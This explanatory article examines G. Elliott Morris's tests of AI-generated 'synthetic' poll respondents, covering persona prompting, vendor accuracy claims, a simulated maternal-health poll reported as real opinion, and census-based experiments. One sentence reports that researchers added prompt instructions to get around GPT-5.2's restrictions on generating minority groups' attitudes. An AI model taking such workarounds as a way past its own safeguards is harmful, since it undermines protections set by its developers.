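# G. Elliott Morris's critique of AI-generated survey respondents in polling

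## How synthetic respondents work and why Morris objects to them

A synthetic respondent is a set of survey answers that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces when someone describes a particular person and tells it to answer as that person. A synthetic sample, which some researchers call a silicon sample, is a collection of these respondents treated as a poll. Several companies sell such samples, mostly to businesses, and news coverage has presented at least one as a finding about what Americans think. G. Elliott Morris, an American polling analyst, argues that synthetic samples cannot replace polls of people. He tested the idea in six reports with the survey firm Verasight between August 2025 and November 2026.

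### How an ordinary poll works

A pollster who wants to know something about every adult in the country can afford to ask only a thousand or so. In the most careful kind of poll, the pollster chooses them at random. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the subject, its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, describes drawing addresses at random from a list of US homes and writing to them by post. Nobody can volunteer for such a poll, whereas cheaper "opt-in" polls take people who sign up online.

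The people who answer a poll never quite match the population. A sample may have too many graduates and too few young men, for example, so the pollster weights the answers. Each young man counts for a little more than one person and each graduate for a little less, until the sample's make-up matches the census. The topline is the weighted percentage of the whole sample giving each answer. A subgroup estimate is the percentage within one group, such as Black adults or independents, and a crosstab is a table of these estimates.

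In March 2026, for example, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,225 randomly recruited adults about weight-loss drugs, and 18 percent said that they or someone in their immediate circle had taken one in the last three months. Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) gives the margin of error as plus or minus 2.9 points. That margin describes sampling error, the random error from interviewing only some people. A different 1,225 adults would have produced a slightly different figure. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which here comes to 2.8 points, and weighting usually adds a little. Four times as many interviews would halve it. A subgroup of 150 people has a margin of 8 points, so pollsters are wary of results for small subgroups.

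### How to make a synthetic respondent

The basic technique is persona prompting, which starts with a written description of a person, called a persona. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) includes a complete example, in which the persona is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in a metropolitan part of South Carolina, with a high school diploma or less and a household income under $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who did not vote in 2024, feels worse off than a year ago and gets his political news from television. The researcher gives the model this description as though it were the record of an earlier interview and tells it to answer what follows as the same participant.

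The researcher then asks the model a question in a pollster's words, such as the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate a person would vote for in the next election to Congress. The researcher lists the permitted answers (Democratic, Republican, don't know) and records what the model returns. In the simplest version, the model gives a single answer. Morris and colleagues instead asked for a probability on each option, so one synthetic respondent might count as 65 percent approving of Donald Trump, 30 percent disapproving and 5 percent unsure. The software repeats this for each persona, a thousand or ten thousand times. The researcher then weights the answers and tabulates toplines and crosstabs, as in ordinary polling.

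Personas can be built from census records, the traits of people in a real survey, or more detailed data. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent whose persona also includes earlier survey answers or behaviour, usually from one real person, though the industry uses the term loosely.

Researchers test a synthetic sample by asking people the same question and calculating the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gaps, in percentage points, between the two sets of results. If 40 percent of people approve of something, 57 percent disapprove and 3 percent don't know, while the synthetic sample gives 38, 62 and 0, the gaps are 2, 5 and 3 points, and the mean absolute error is 3.3 points. Researchers can make sampling error very small because they can easily generate thousands more personas. Most of the gap is model error, a systematic slant in the model's answers, which adding personas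 doesn't reduce. A margin of error based on the number of synthetic respondents therefore doesn't measure how far their answers are from those of real people.

### What the companies sell

The attraction is plain enough. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. The consultancy EY spent six months and a seven-figure sum surveying 3,600 affluent investors in 2025, and Aaru, a New York start-up, says it reproduced the survey in a day with simulated ones. (Rich investors are an expensive case. Morris and colleagues put the price of 15,000 interviews with ordinary Americans on Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, under five dollars each.)

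Aaru's founders were 19, 18 and 15 when they started the company in March 2024. In December 2025 it raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, with annual recurring revenue below $10 million, according to Roytburg (2026) in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*. Its clients include McDonald's and Bayer. In *How a simulation works*, Aaru says it builds its populations from public records and licensed data on purchases, store visits and searches. It says it checks them mainly against what people do, and treats surveys as one more test.

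Its main published accuracy figures come from the EY exercise, which it ran without seeing EY's results. On 53 questions, the simulated answers differed from the human ones by 7.1 points on average, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.90. The average difference is more useful because Spearman correlation measures only whether the answers rank in the same order. A simulation that gave three options 80, 15 and 5 percent would score a perfect 1 against survey results of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

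On some questions, Aaru counts its simulation's failure to match the survey as a success. In EY's survey, 82 percent of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser. The simulation gave 43 percent, and industry studies put the share who actually do at 20 to 30 percent. "People lie," Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told a conference, Roytburg reports. People often don't do what they say they will, but by this reasoning Aaru can claim success whether or not its simulation matches the survey. The blinding also covered only EY's results, not the industry figures, which a language model could have seen in training.

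Electric Twin, a London firm, builds what it calls a synthetic audience from a client's customer data and a language model. Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, an entry in a market-research directory, advertises accuracy of "up to 96% (1-MAE)", which means 100 minus the mean absolute error. neuroflash, a competitor, traces the claim to Electric Twin's own test on 11,000 personas. That test compared the personas' answers with human answers the company had kept out of the model and found an average error of 4.5 points. The Times of London, a client, told Digiday that it got about 92 percent accuracy after holding back a tenth of its audience for the check.

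Percentages of this kind make estimates look more accurate than they are. Suppose a question has five options whose true shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Someone who knew nothing could guess 20 percent for each, be off by 12 points on average, and score 88. Morris's most elaborate synthetic poll would score about 93 on this scale, and he still does not think it is good enough to replace a survey.

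Electric Twin also paid for a study of 7,755 people in Britain, described in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026). The two researchers registered their plan in advance and disclosed that they hold shares in the company. They gave the same questionnaire to people from seven online survey services, and on most questions the synthetic audience's results fell within the range of the seven. That range was wide, however, with voting estimates differing by 10 to 20 points from one service to another, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. Falling within such a wide range is not much of an achievement, and the study may be better evidence against relying on any single online panel than for replacing them all.

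Gallup, which has polled Americans for some 90 years, is more cautious. In 2026 it announced research with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in autumn 2025. The resulting digital twins use those interviews to predict answers to new questions. Gallup gives no accuracy figure, saying only that early results were close enough to human ones to justify continuing the research, particularly on questions close to the interview topics. It will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates, and it promises never to describe them in a way that implies people gave them.

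### The maternal health "poll"

That last promise addresses a real problem. On 19 March 2026 Heartland Forward (2026), a non-profit in Arkansas, announced a poll showing that 88 percent of Americans view deaths from pregnancy and childbirth as a serious problem. Aaru had produced the results without asking anyone any questions, but the press release described the method as "simulation-based polling" of "general-population adults".

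Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reports that nearly 60 percent of "respondents" said they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. These respondents are AI personas with no relatives or memories to draw on, so the figure can only be an estimate of how many people would say this, but it is presented as if people had said it. The same document describes Aaru's approach as free of the bias that affects traditional polling.

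The news site Axios covered the launch that day in *Olivia Walton* (2026), which cited Aaru's finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses but did not at first tell readers what Aaru was. Axios later added the words "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change, but it kept the phrase "a majority of people". That claim is based on simulated figures of 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses. Aaru's simulation of the EY survey was off by an average of 7 points, and a similar error here could mean there is no majority. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) reported the 88 percent as a share of Americans, relying on the non-profit's account.

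Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab, and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded to the episode in a New York Times guest essay. According to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, they argue that polling data are valuable only because they sum up what actual people believe.

### Morris's objection

Morris had been making a similar case since the previous summer. He used to run the polling and forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and now writes the newsletter *Strength In Numbers*, which shares its name with his 2022 book on how polls work. Verasight fields his polls.

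Verasight also sells surveys of real people. It could lose customers to a cheap substitute that worked, so it has a financial interest in the findings, and Morris is both its client and its co-author. The reports may still be right, and the June 2026 report includes its prompts and question wording for anyone to check. But readers need to consider them alongside work by researchers with no such stake.

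Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, begins with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer called Multivac interviews one representative citizen, infers how everybody else would have voted and appoints the government. Morris thinks opinion polling is edging toward the same arrangement, and cites Aaru as an example. In his subtitle, he charges that mimicking respondents with AI "betrays the public" and gives inaccurate answers to key questions. Only the charge of inaccuracy depends on test results. Kennedy, at Pew, takes a view close to the first charge, arguing that pollsters should go on asking people even if AI comes to imitate their answers more accurately, because polls give the public a voice.

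By June 2026 Morris and colleagues had stated the objection more exactly. They argued that a synthetic sample predicts opinion rather than measuring it as a poll does, and that the prediction can be only as good as the model behind it. Asking a thousand people about a new zoning law produces new data. A synthetic sample adds none, since everything in it comes from the training text, the persona or the prompt. The prompt they print tells the model to give "don't know" a probability of 2 to 5 percent on familiar questions and 18 to 35 percent on obscure ones, so the researchers partly set the share of undecided people in the results. If farmers turned against a tariff last week, interviews could pick up the change, but a model trained last year could not unless someone supplied that information.

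One reply to Morris is that pollsters use models too. When they weight a poll, they assume that the few young men who answered have similar views to the many who didn't, which is a large assumption when 99 people in 100 don't respond. Some pollsters rely on models more heavily, using multilevel regression and post-stratification, which Cerina and Duch use in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* to estimate opinion in US states from unrepresentative samples. The analyst fits a regression to survey answers to estimate how each type of person responds, such as white women over 65 with degrees in Ohio. Estimates for small groups draw partly on data from similar groups. The analyst then multiplies each estimate by the number of such people in the census and adds up the results.

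Morris accepts the comparison. He and his colleagues say that this technique also yields predictions, not measurements. But it works from fresh human answers to the question being studied, so its estimate changes when those answers do. A language model has learned to predict text from many sources and has not been fitted to the relationship between people's traits and their answers to that particular question. A company could train the model further on survey data, but Morris and his colleagues point out that for a new question, the company would have to run the survey first, which would leave little to simulate.

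The distinction is less sharp than that suggests. Gallup's digital twins are based on recent human answers, though to other questions, and Gallup is trying to find out how fast their accuracy falls as new questions become less like the old ones. Koh's point about heirs also has some merit when a client wants to know what people will do, because predictions can be checked against their later behavior, and a simulation might well come closer than a survey. No later event can show whether someone approves of the president, so the person's own answer is about the best evidence available.

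A prediction can be more accurate than a bad measurement, and sellers of synthetic samples would say that a poll with a 1 percent response rate is a bad measurement. Morris and colleagues put the burden of proof on the sellers, which seems right because a buyer who has only the synthetic figures cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one. The strongest proof is an out-of-sample test, on a question or event whose answer could not have been in the model's training data. In Morris's first study, as FlowingData quotes it, models missed the real percentages by 4 to 23 points. In a later one, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they did worse than that day's polling averages.

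## Tests that put the same questions to people and to AI versions of them

In each of his first four studies, which Verasight published between August 2025 and January 2026, Morris writes a persona for each person who has answered a Verasight poll and has a language model use it to answer the same questions. Every real person has a synthetic counterpart, so Morris can compare the two samples as a whole, by group or person by person.

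In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) created AI personas of 1,500 adults whom Verasight had polled that June. Each persona listed the person's age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and Morris prompted the model to choose the permitted answer most likely for someone like that. According to Al-Sibai, in *Political Pollsters Are Trying to Save Money by Polling AI*, Morris tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to the small, cheap GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had the smallest average error, 4 points, compared with 23 for the worst model. It also beat o3 and GPT-5, which Morris tried after drafting the report.

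### Trump's approval rating and a question about zoning

In the poll, 42 percent of people approved of Trump, 55 percent disapproved and 3 percent didn't know. GPT-4o mini's figures were 39, 60 and 0 percent, a mean absolute error of 3.7 points. Ben Leff, Verasight's chief executive and Morris's co-author on the later reports, rounds the error to 4 in a slide deck (Leff, 2025, *Putting academic research to work*). News stories often subtract disapproval from approval, and on that measure Trump was at minus 13 in the poll and minus 21 in the model's answers.

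Some of the 3.7 points could be sampling error. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 2.5 points for a poll of almost the same size. Even a model that matched American opinion exactly would differ from a sample of 1,500, but on this question only by about one point on average. None of the first four reports allows for this error.

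Morris also asked about a less familiar subject, limiting cities' power to pass zoning rules that block dense housing. This is part of the "Abundance Agenda", a set of proposals for Democrats to get more housing and infrastructure built. Of the people, 28 percent wanted to limit the rules, 43 percent wanted to leave them alone and 29 percent didn't know. GPT-4o mini gave 59, 41 and 0, a mean error of 20.7 points with the wrong side ahead. A politician with only the synthetic figures would have thought zoning reform was popular, but Morris (2025), in *New poll*, singled it out as the exception in an otherwise popular agenda.

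The model almost never answered "don't know" to either question. In a passage that a commenter at Strength In Numbers quotes, Morris writes that AIs "eliminate that uncertainty" because they learn to predict the next word in a text. But the prompt is enough to explain much of the pattern. Suppose 3 percent of every type of voter is unsure about Trump. "Don't know" would then never be the most likely answer for any persona, so a model that gave the most likely answer each time would never return it, even if it knew the true shares.

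That doesn't explain why the model got the zoning question backwards. Among people who had an opinion, 61 percent wanted to keep the rules, and a model making good guesses would have exaggerated that majority. Morris treats the question as out of sample because the debate over the agenda came after the model's training data ended. But that can't fully explain the error either, since Americans were arguing about zoning long before anyone called it part of an Abundance Agenda. Another commenter at Strength In Numbers argues, more convincingly, that how often an opinion appears in writing is a poor guide to how many people hold it.

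### Groups and individuals

GPT-4o mini's subgroup estimates for Trump's approval rating were off by 8 points on average. It estimated that 85 percent of Black adults disapproved of him, compared with 70 percent in the poll, and that 76 percent of the youngest adults did, compared with 68 percent. Both groups lean Democratic, and the model overstated that lean. Its estimate for Hispanic adults was off by 4 points in the opposite direction.

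Later reports give larger errors than the original figures support. The second and third put the average subgroup error at more than 10 points, and the June 2026 report says the errors for Black and Hispanic adults averaged roughly 15 points.

The comparison is also less reliable for small groups. If about 180 of the 1,500 people were Black, the poll's own margin of error for them was about 7 points, so a 15-point gap is probably a real failure of the AI versions. The 30-point error for Pacific Islanders, in a summary quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), means very little because a national sample of this size would usually include fewer than ten of them.

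The model misclassified roughly 20 percent of Trump's opponents as supporters and about 20 percent of his supporters as opponents. These rates must be approximate, because exactly 20 percent each way would have put Trump's approval near 45 percent, and the model gave 39. Most of the errors cancel out in the overall approval figure, but they still distort relationships such as how closely support for Trump is tied to age.

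### Whether more information helps

Morris's synthetic respondents became less accurate when he gave the model more information. He put 50 example personas in the prompt, each with the real person's answer to the question, so that the model could pick up the pattern. The error rose from 4 points to 6, and the correlation between real and synthetic subgroup figures fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, went further. They compared four setups:

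- the best model from the first study, with its original prompt (this report calls it GPT-4o, though the first names GPT-4o mini);
- the same model, with an instruction to reason step by step and official records of whether each person voted in 2024;
- GPT-5 with the same additions;
- GPT-5 with those additions and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

On Trump's approval rating, the original setup came closest and the fullest one did worst. On the generic ballot, the fullest setup did best, coming within a point of the poll. One of the two middle setups did best on immigration, a question about whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. The fullest setup was off by 11.3 points on that question. With only two possible answers, an error of that size would turn an even split into about 61 to 39.

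A different setup won on each of the three questions, but this would happen more than a third of the time if all four setups were equally good and only luck separated them. The study shows that a newer model and a much fuller persona gave no dependable improvement, but its evidence is too weak to show that extra information generally does harm.

It also leaves a buyer with no good way to choose a setup without running the survey, since the figures don't show which setups are bad. Morris and colleagues consider tuning the setup on something already known, such as the last election, but think this could make answers to other questions worse. In their own test, the setup that was best on the generic ballot gave the worst estimate of Trump's approval. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found large differences between models and severe sensitivity to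 prompt wording.

Giving the model people's opinions on tariffs helped it match more individuals, but some of the totals got worse. This can happen because totals depend on whether mistakes cancel. A model that misplaces 100 of 1,000 people in each direction still gets the totals exactly right, while one that misplaces only 100 people, all in the same direction, is off by 10 points. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model was assigning undecided people to one side.

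Extra information helped more in the third study, on coffee, where it was directly relevant to the questions. Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, surveyed 1,519 adults and first gave GPT-5 the usual personas, which contained nothing about coffee. The mean error was 19.8 points. In the survey, 56 percent of people drank coffee at least once a day and 17 percent never did, compared with 91 percent and zero among the AI respondents. Of the AI respondents, 92 percent had bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year, compared with 47 percent of people surveyed.

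Morris and Leff then added people's answers about how often they drank coffee, what they spent on it and how often they had been to Starbucks. On a question about Starbucks' prices compared with other chains', the error fell from 20 points to 9. On a choice between six invented autumn drinks, it fell from 18 to 11. The report calls the second drop "exactly 50%", but it is 39 percent. People were fairly evenly divided over the drinks, and four of the six got between 18 and 21 percent each. Without the added answers, the model gave 66 percent to one, a pumpkin latte called Autumn Ember.

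Even in the improved version, no simulated respondent said that Starbucks' prices were about the same as its rivals'. The model also underestimated the Net Promoter Scores of all four brands, by an average of 18 points. This score, a standard measure in market research, is the percentage of people who rate their willingness to recommend a brand at 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below.

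Halving the error on a question is a real gain, and Morris and Leff call it promising. But the added answers came from the same people in the same survey. A coffee company would first have to ask its customers most of a questionnaire, and could skip only the last few questions.

### Which questions suit the method

Morris and Leff compare the 19.8-point error on coffee with the error of a few points in the first study, and conclude that synthetic samples do better on politics than on shopping. The comparison overstates the advantage on politics, because the lower figure comes from the best of several models, on questions where party predicts most of the answers. Zoning is also a political topic, and the error there was slightly larger than the average for coffee.

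The fourth study, Morris and Leff's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (2026), compares topics more fairly because Morris invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit the questions instead of choosing them himself. Morris and Leff put the questions to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2, with personas that now included each person's 2024 vote. On 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the mean error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. The error on politics was about three times the earlier error on Trump's approval rating.

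The model did best on questions about whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable (an error of 2.5 points), whether capitalism is working for the average American (3.4) and whether people would like to visit a theme park called Trump Land (3.8). It did worst on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones (33) and whether people had personally received inadequate medical care (30).

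Morris and Leff explain the pattern with two conditions. The model must have information about how different groups behave on the subject, which usually means people have written a lot about it. Someone's party, age or race must also predict their answer. Trump's approval rating meets both. Coffee meets neither very well, since nothing in the description of a 39-year-old Republican in Florida shows whether he likes lattes.

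The second condition seems to matter more. Trump Land doesn't exist, so there can be little writing about who wants to go, but a person's vote makes the answer easy to guess. Americans write constantly about health care, but the model did worst on that subject. None of the four reports compares the language model with an ordinary statistical model given the same facts, so they don't show how much the language model adds when the persona already includes the person's vote.

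The single-answer prompt also makes the second condition matter more than it needs to. A model that gives everyone in a group the majority answer is off by only 5 points if 95 percent of the group agree, but by far more if the group is evenly divided. Verasight's companion page of the same title has full results for some of the questions, and the table below shows two of them beside the two from the first study. The last column shows the error from giving every answer an equal share, as someone with no information might.

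| Question | People (%) | Model (%) | Model's mean error | Error of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's job performance: approve, disapprove, don't know | 42, 55, 3 | 39, 60, 0 | 3.7 | 20.2 |
| Zoning rules: limit, keep, don't know | 28, 43, 29 | 59, 41, 0 | 20.7 | 6.4 |
| Importance of a degree in today's job market: five answers, from extremely important to very unimportant | 20, 43, 23, 10, 5 | 0, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 23.0 | 10.2 |
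| How often it was easy to get health care: always, usually, sometimes, never | 43, 35, 15, 7 | 0, 40, 60, 0 | 25.0 | 14.0 |

The ignorant guess beats the model comfortably on three of these four questions, but these are only examples, and the model did far better on some of the others. The failures also differ. On the value of a degree, the model identified the most popular answer but gave it for every persona, mainly because the prompt asked for one answer per persona. A prompt that asked for probabilities might have done much better, and Morris switched to one later in 2026.

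When asked how easy it was to get health care, people most often answered "always", which no persona did. Every persona with an income under $50,000 answered "sometimes", but only 17 percent of real people in that bracket did. The share of people who said care was always or usually easy to get rose from 73 percent in the lowest income bracket to 84 percent in the highest, while the share of personas rose from zero to 96 percent. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) reports the same exaggeration of differences between groups in Pew's own tests.

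The model did so badly on questions that let people tick several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. One asked which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight, from a list that included a house cat and a velociraptor. Across all these questions, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people had ticked. Guessing person by person could also produce this, because a typical person probably doesn't tick an option that only 40 percent choose.

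Morris and Leff also say that the model makes its percentages too even, but the evidence suggests the opposite. When they plotted the model's percentages against the real ones, the slope of the line was 0.82, where a perfect match would give 1. They take this to mean that the model avoids extremes, but scattered guesses also flatten a line. In the table, the model gave 100 percent to one answer and zero to another, when 43 percent of people had chosen each. Those two estimates average 50, which is close to the real figure, so a fitted line doesn't show that both are extreme and badly wrong. By March 2026 Morris was describing the problem differently, writing in FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that simulated respondents tend to cluster around one answer more than people do.

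### Limits of the design

All four studies treat the Verasight panel's answers as correct, though Verasight has a stake in the result. Another firm's online panel might have given somewhat different answers, as the British comparison of seven services suggests. That could change how we judge a 4-point error, but it would hardly justify a model's estimate that 91 percent of Americans drink coffee every day.

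Morris and his colleagues used only OpenAI's models, so the results may not hold for other models. Their prompts were simple, and in the fourth study the model answered each question separately, without seeing the persona's earlier answers. Morris and Leff expect that a single continuous interview would work better. GPT-5.2 also has restrictions on generating the attitudes of minority groups. They added instructions to get around these restrictions but did not report how the instructions affected the answers.

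Another weakness of these tests favours the models. In November 2026 Verasight acknowledged that almost all tests of synthetic respondents, including its own, had used outcomes that the models could have seen in training. The training data can't have included the exact results of a new poll, but it did include years of polls on Trump, so a model can score well on his approval rating by repeating what pollsters have already found.

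In June 2026, Morris and colleagues built a more elaborate setup to see whether these early ones had been too sparse for a fair test of the method.

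## Tests of a synthetic poll built from census data

Morris and colleagues named this setup THESEUS and meant it to be the strongest version of the method they could build. In the earlier studies, every persona copied someone who had just answered the poll. A company selling synthetic polls has no such respondents to copy, so THESEUS uses a population built from census records.

### How THESEUS works

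The researchers first draw 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large survey whose individual records the Census Bureau publishes without names. Each record gives a real person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and local area. The researchers then add facts about the area, such as its median income, racial make-up and 2020 vote.

Census records contain nothing about politics, so Morris and colleagues predicted it from survey data. They pooled ten Verasight surveys from May 2025 to March 2026, about 15,000 interviews, and estimated how party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits vary with demographic traits and location. They then gave each synthetic person a value for each predicted characteristic, drawn at random from the estimate for people like them. If 60 percent of people with a certain profile are Democrats, a synthetic person with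 that profile has a 60 percent chance of being assigned that party.

GPT-5.4 then reads each persona and gives a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. Finally, the researchers weight the sample to match census totals for demographic traits and the pooled surveys' totals for political ones.

They also tried an optional extra step. They asked the model to research each topic and estimate the national percentages directly, without personas. They then moved the personas' probabilities until the sample's average lay halfway between its original value and this national estimate. For a yes-or-no question, if p is a persona's original probability of answering yes, the new probability q is given by

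log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + c

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of a yes, and c is the same for every persona. Suppose two personas have probabilities of 90 and 30 percent, which average 60, and the national estimate is 50. The target is 55, and a c of about −0.34 reaches it by lowering the two probabilities to 86.5 and 23.5 percent. Working with log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 100 percent and changes the probabilities of personas with firm views least.

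The shift helped, especially on recent events, though Morris and colleagues don't say by how much. They acknowledge that it makes the synthetic poll a hybrid, since half of each national figure now comes from the model's direct guess at the number a poll is supposed to measure.

### Results on 16 questions

THESEUS's estimates differed from the real answers in the pooled surveys by an average of 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points on the generic ballot and 2.1 on Trump's approval rating. The largest errors were 12.8 points on a question about how much people had heard about the January 2026 US strike on Venezuela and 11.0 on one about trade-offs in the federal budget.

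The two best results depend heavily on real interviews. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variance in answers to those two questions. THESEUS took all three traits from Verasight's surveys and then weighted the sample to match those surveys' totals. Someone with the same data could probably also have come close without a language model.

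Morris and colleagues attribute the Venezuela error to the strike happening after the model's training data ended. But the question described the strike, and the model did fairly well on another recent military operation, in Iran, with an error of 4.6 points. The Iran question asked whether the operation was a good use of taxpayers' money. A persona's party predicts that answer well, and much better than it predicts how much news someone has seen about Venezuela.

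The researchers' prompt may have caused some of the other large errors. It tells the model that many Americans have never considered DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform or deportation policy, and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. Questions on those four subjects produced four of the five largest errors. Deportation, which had an error of 9.2 points, is not an obscure topic. On a question with three possible answers, overstating "don't know" by 14 points would be enough to produce an error of that size. The instruction was presumably meant to correct a problem in the earlier studies, in which the model hardly ever answered "don't know", and it may have overcorrected.

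Subgroup estimates were again worse than toplines. The mean error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The synthetic poll understated how far left Democrats lean and how far right Republicans lean, whereas the single-answer prompts of the earlier studies had tended to exaggerate differences between groups. Morris and colleagues find it paradoxical that the model did not have this problem with Black voters, young people or graduates, who also lean heavily one way.

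The way they built the personas may explain this. They predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate models, each using only demographic traits and location. If they also drew the three traits separately, a synthetic Democrat would have been no more likely to have voted for Kamala Harris than a synthetic Republican of the same age, race, education and area. The sample would then have contained many Democrats who had voted for Trump, and placing them near the middle would have been correct. Race and age groups would have been affected much less, because the models used race and age to predict the three traits.

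Morris and colleagues count these predicted traits as a source of error. They find that the traits miss the real distributions by about 3.6 points on average, and they attribute the remaining 3 points of the 6.6-point error to the language model. That subtraction isn't valid, because the 3.6 points measure errors in traits, not in answers, and errors from two sources can partly cancel or make each other worse.

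Of the changes tested, asking the model to reason step by step through each persona's politics and background helped most, cutting the mean error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as the full one. Combining GPT with Claude, a model from another company, left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two make many of the same mistakes. Putting current news in the prompt made most answers worse. The model based every persona's answers on the news summary and the national opinion it inferred from that summary, so the personas became too alike.

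The researchers compared these versions on the same 16 questions they used for the final score. This tends to make the method look better than it is, since some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into bias and variance. Bias is how far the estimate would be from the truth on average if someone repeated the whole exercise many times. Variance measures how much the results would scatter around their own average. The two combine in a simple formula:

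expected squared error = bias² + variance

Interviewing more people reduces the variance, which is proportional to 1/n for a simple random sample of n people, but does not change the bias.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a question to which 40 percent of people but 60 percent of synthetic respondents would say yes, a bias of 20 points. With 100 synthetic respondents, the standard error is about 5 points, so the expected squared error is 400 + 24, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent. With 10,000, the interval narrows to between 59 and 61 percent, which makes the estimate look far more certain, but the expected squared error is still just over 400 because the bias has not changed.

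When Morris and colleagues raised the number of synthetic respondents in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, the mean error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If sampling had caused the error, ten times as many respondents would have cut it to about 2.2 points. The errors for party groups stayed near 11 points throughout.

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much error a real poll of the same size would have by drawing 100 random samples of 1,000 people from the real survey data and comparing each with the full results. On most questions, THESEUS was much further off than these samples. They say it came close on Trump's approval rating and the generic ballot, a result they call "genuinely impressive". But by the ordinary sampling formula, a random sample of 1,000 should be off by about 1 point on average on the approval question, half of THESEUS's error.

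Another way to read the 6.6-point average is as the size of the random sample that would do as badly. The same formula gives 25 to 30 people for a question with four possible answers and about 400 for the generic ballot. These figures are rough, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods.

Huang and colleagues estimated how many real respondents would be as informative as a model's answers. On 385 opinion questions from Pew, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was equivalent to about 58 people, and a poll of that size has a margin of error of 13 points. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six models with small random groups from the World Values Survey, using questions on economic views and well-being in four countries. The average answer of two people was closer to the truth than the synthetic average in 60.8 percent of cases,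 and the average of 128 people was closer in 97.6 percent. Both studies used models older than GPT-5.4, so newer ones may match larger samples.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) tests margins of error calculated as if synthetic answers were interviews. The answers were ratings that GPT-3.5 had produced for people in a large American election survey. The confidence intervals contained the true average in only 3 percent of cases.

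Ordinary polls have bias too. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races. The polls typically missed a candidate's share of the vote by about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the pollsters' margins of error implied. It is therefore unfair to compare a synthetic sample only with ideal random samples. Election results allow a fairer comparison, because real and synthetic polls can both get them wrong.

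### The 2026 Senate races

For the November 2026 elections, Verasight extended THESEUS to states and tested it on 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have seen the results.

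The report compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day, using the root-mean-square error on the margin between the two main candidates. To calculate it, one squares the error in each race, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large misses extra weight. (An error of 8 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share, so these figures aren't comparable with the 6.6 points above.)

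Part of the error is a lean that all the races share, and the rest varies from race to race. As before, the square of the total error equals the square of the lean plus the square of the varying part. For the synthetic forecasts, the varying part is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 | 6.4 |
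| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error remaining without the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

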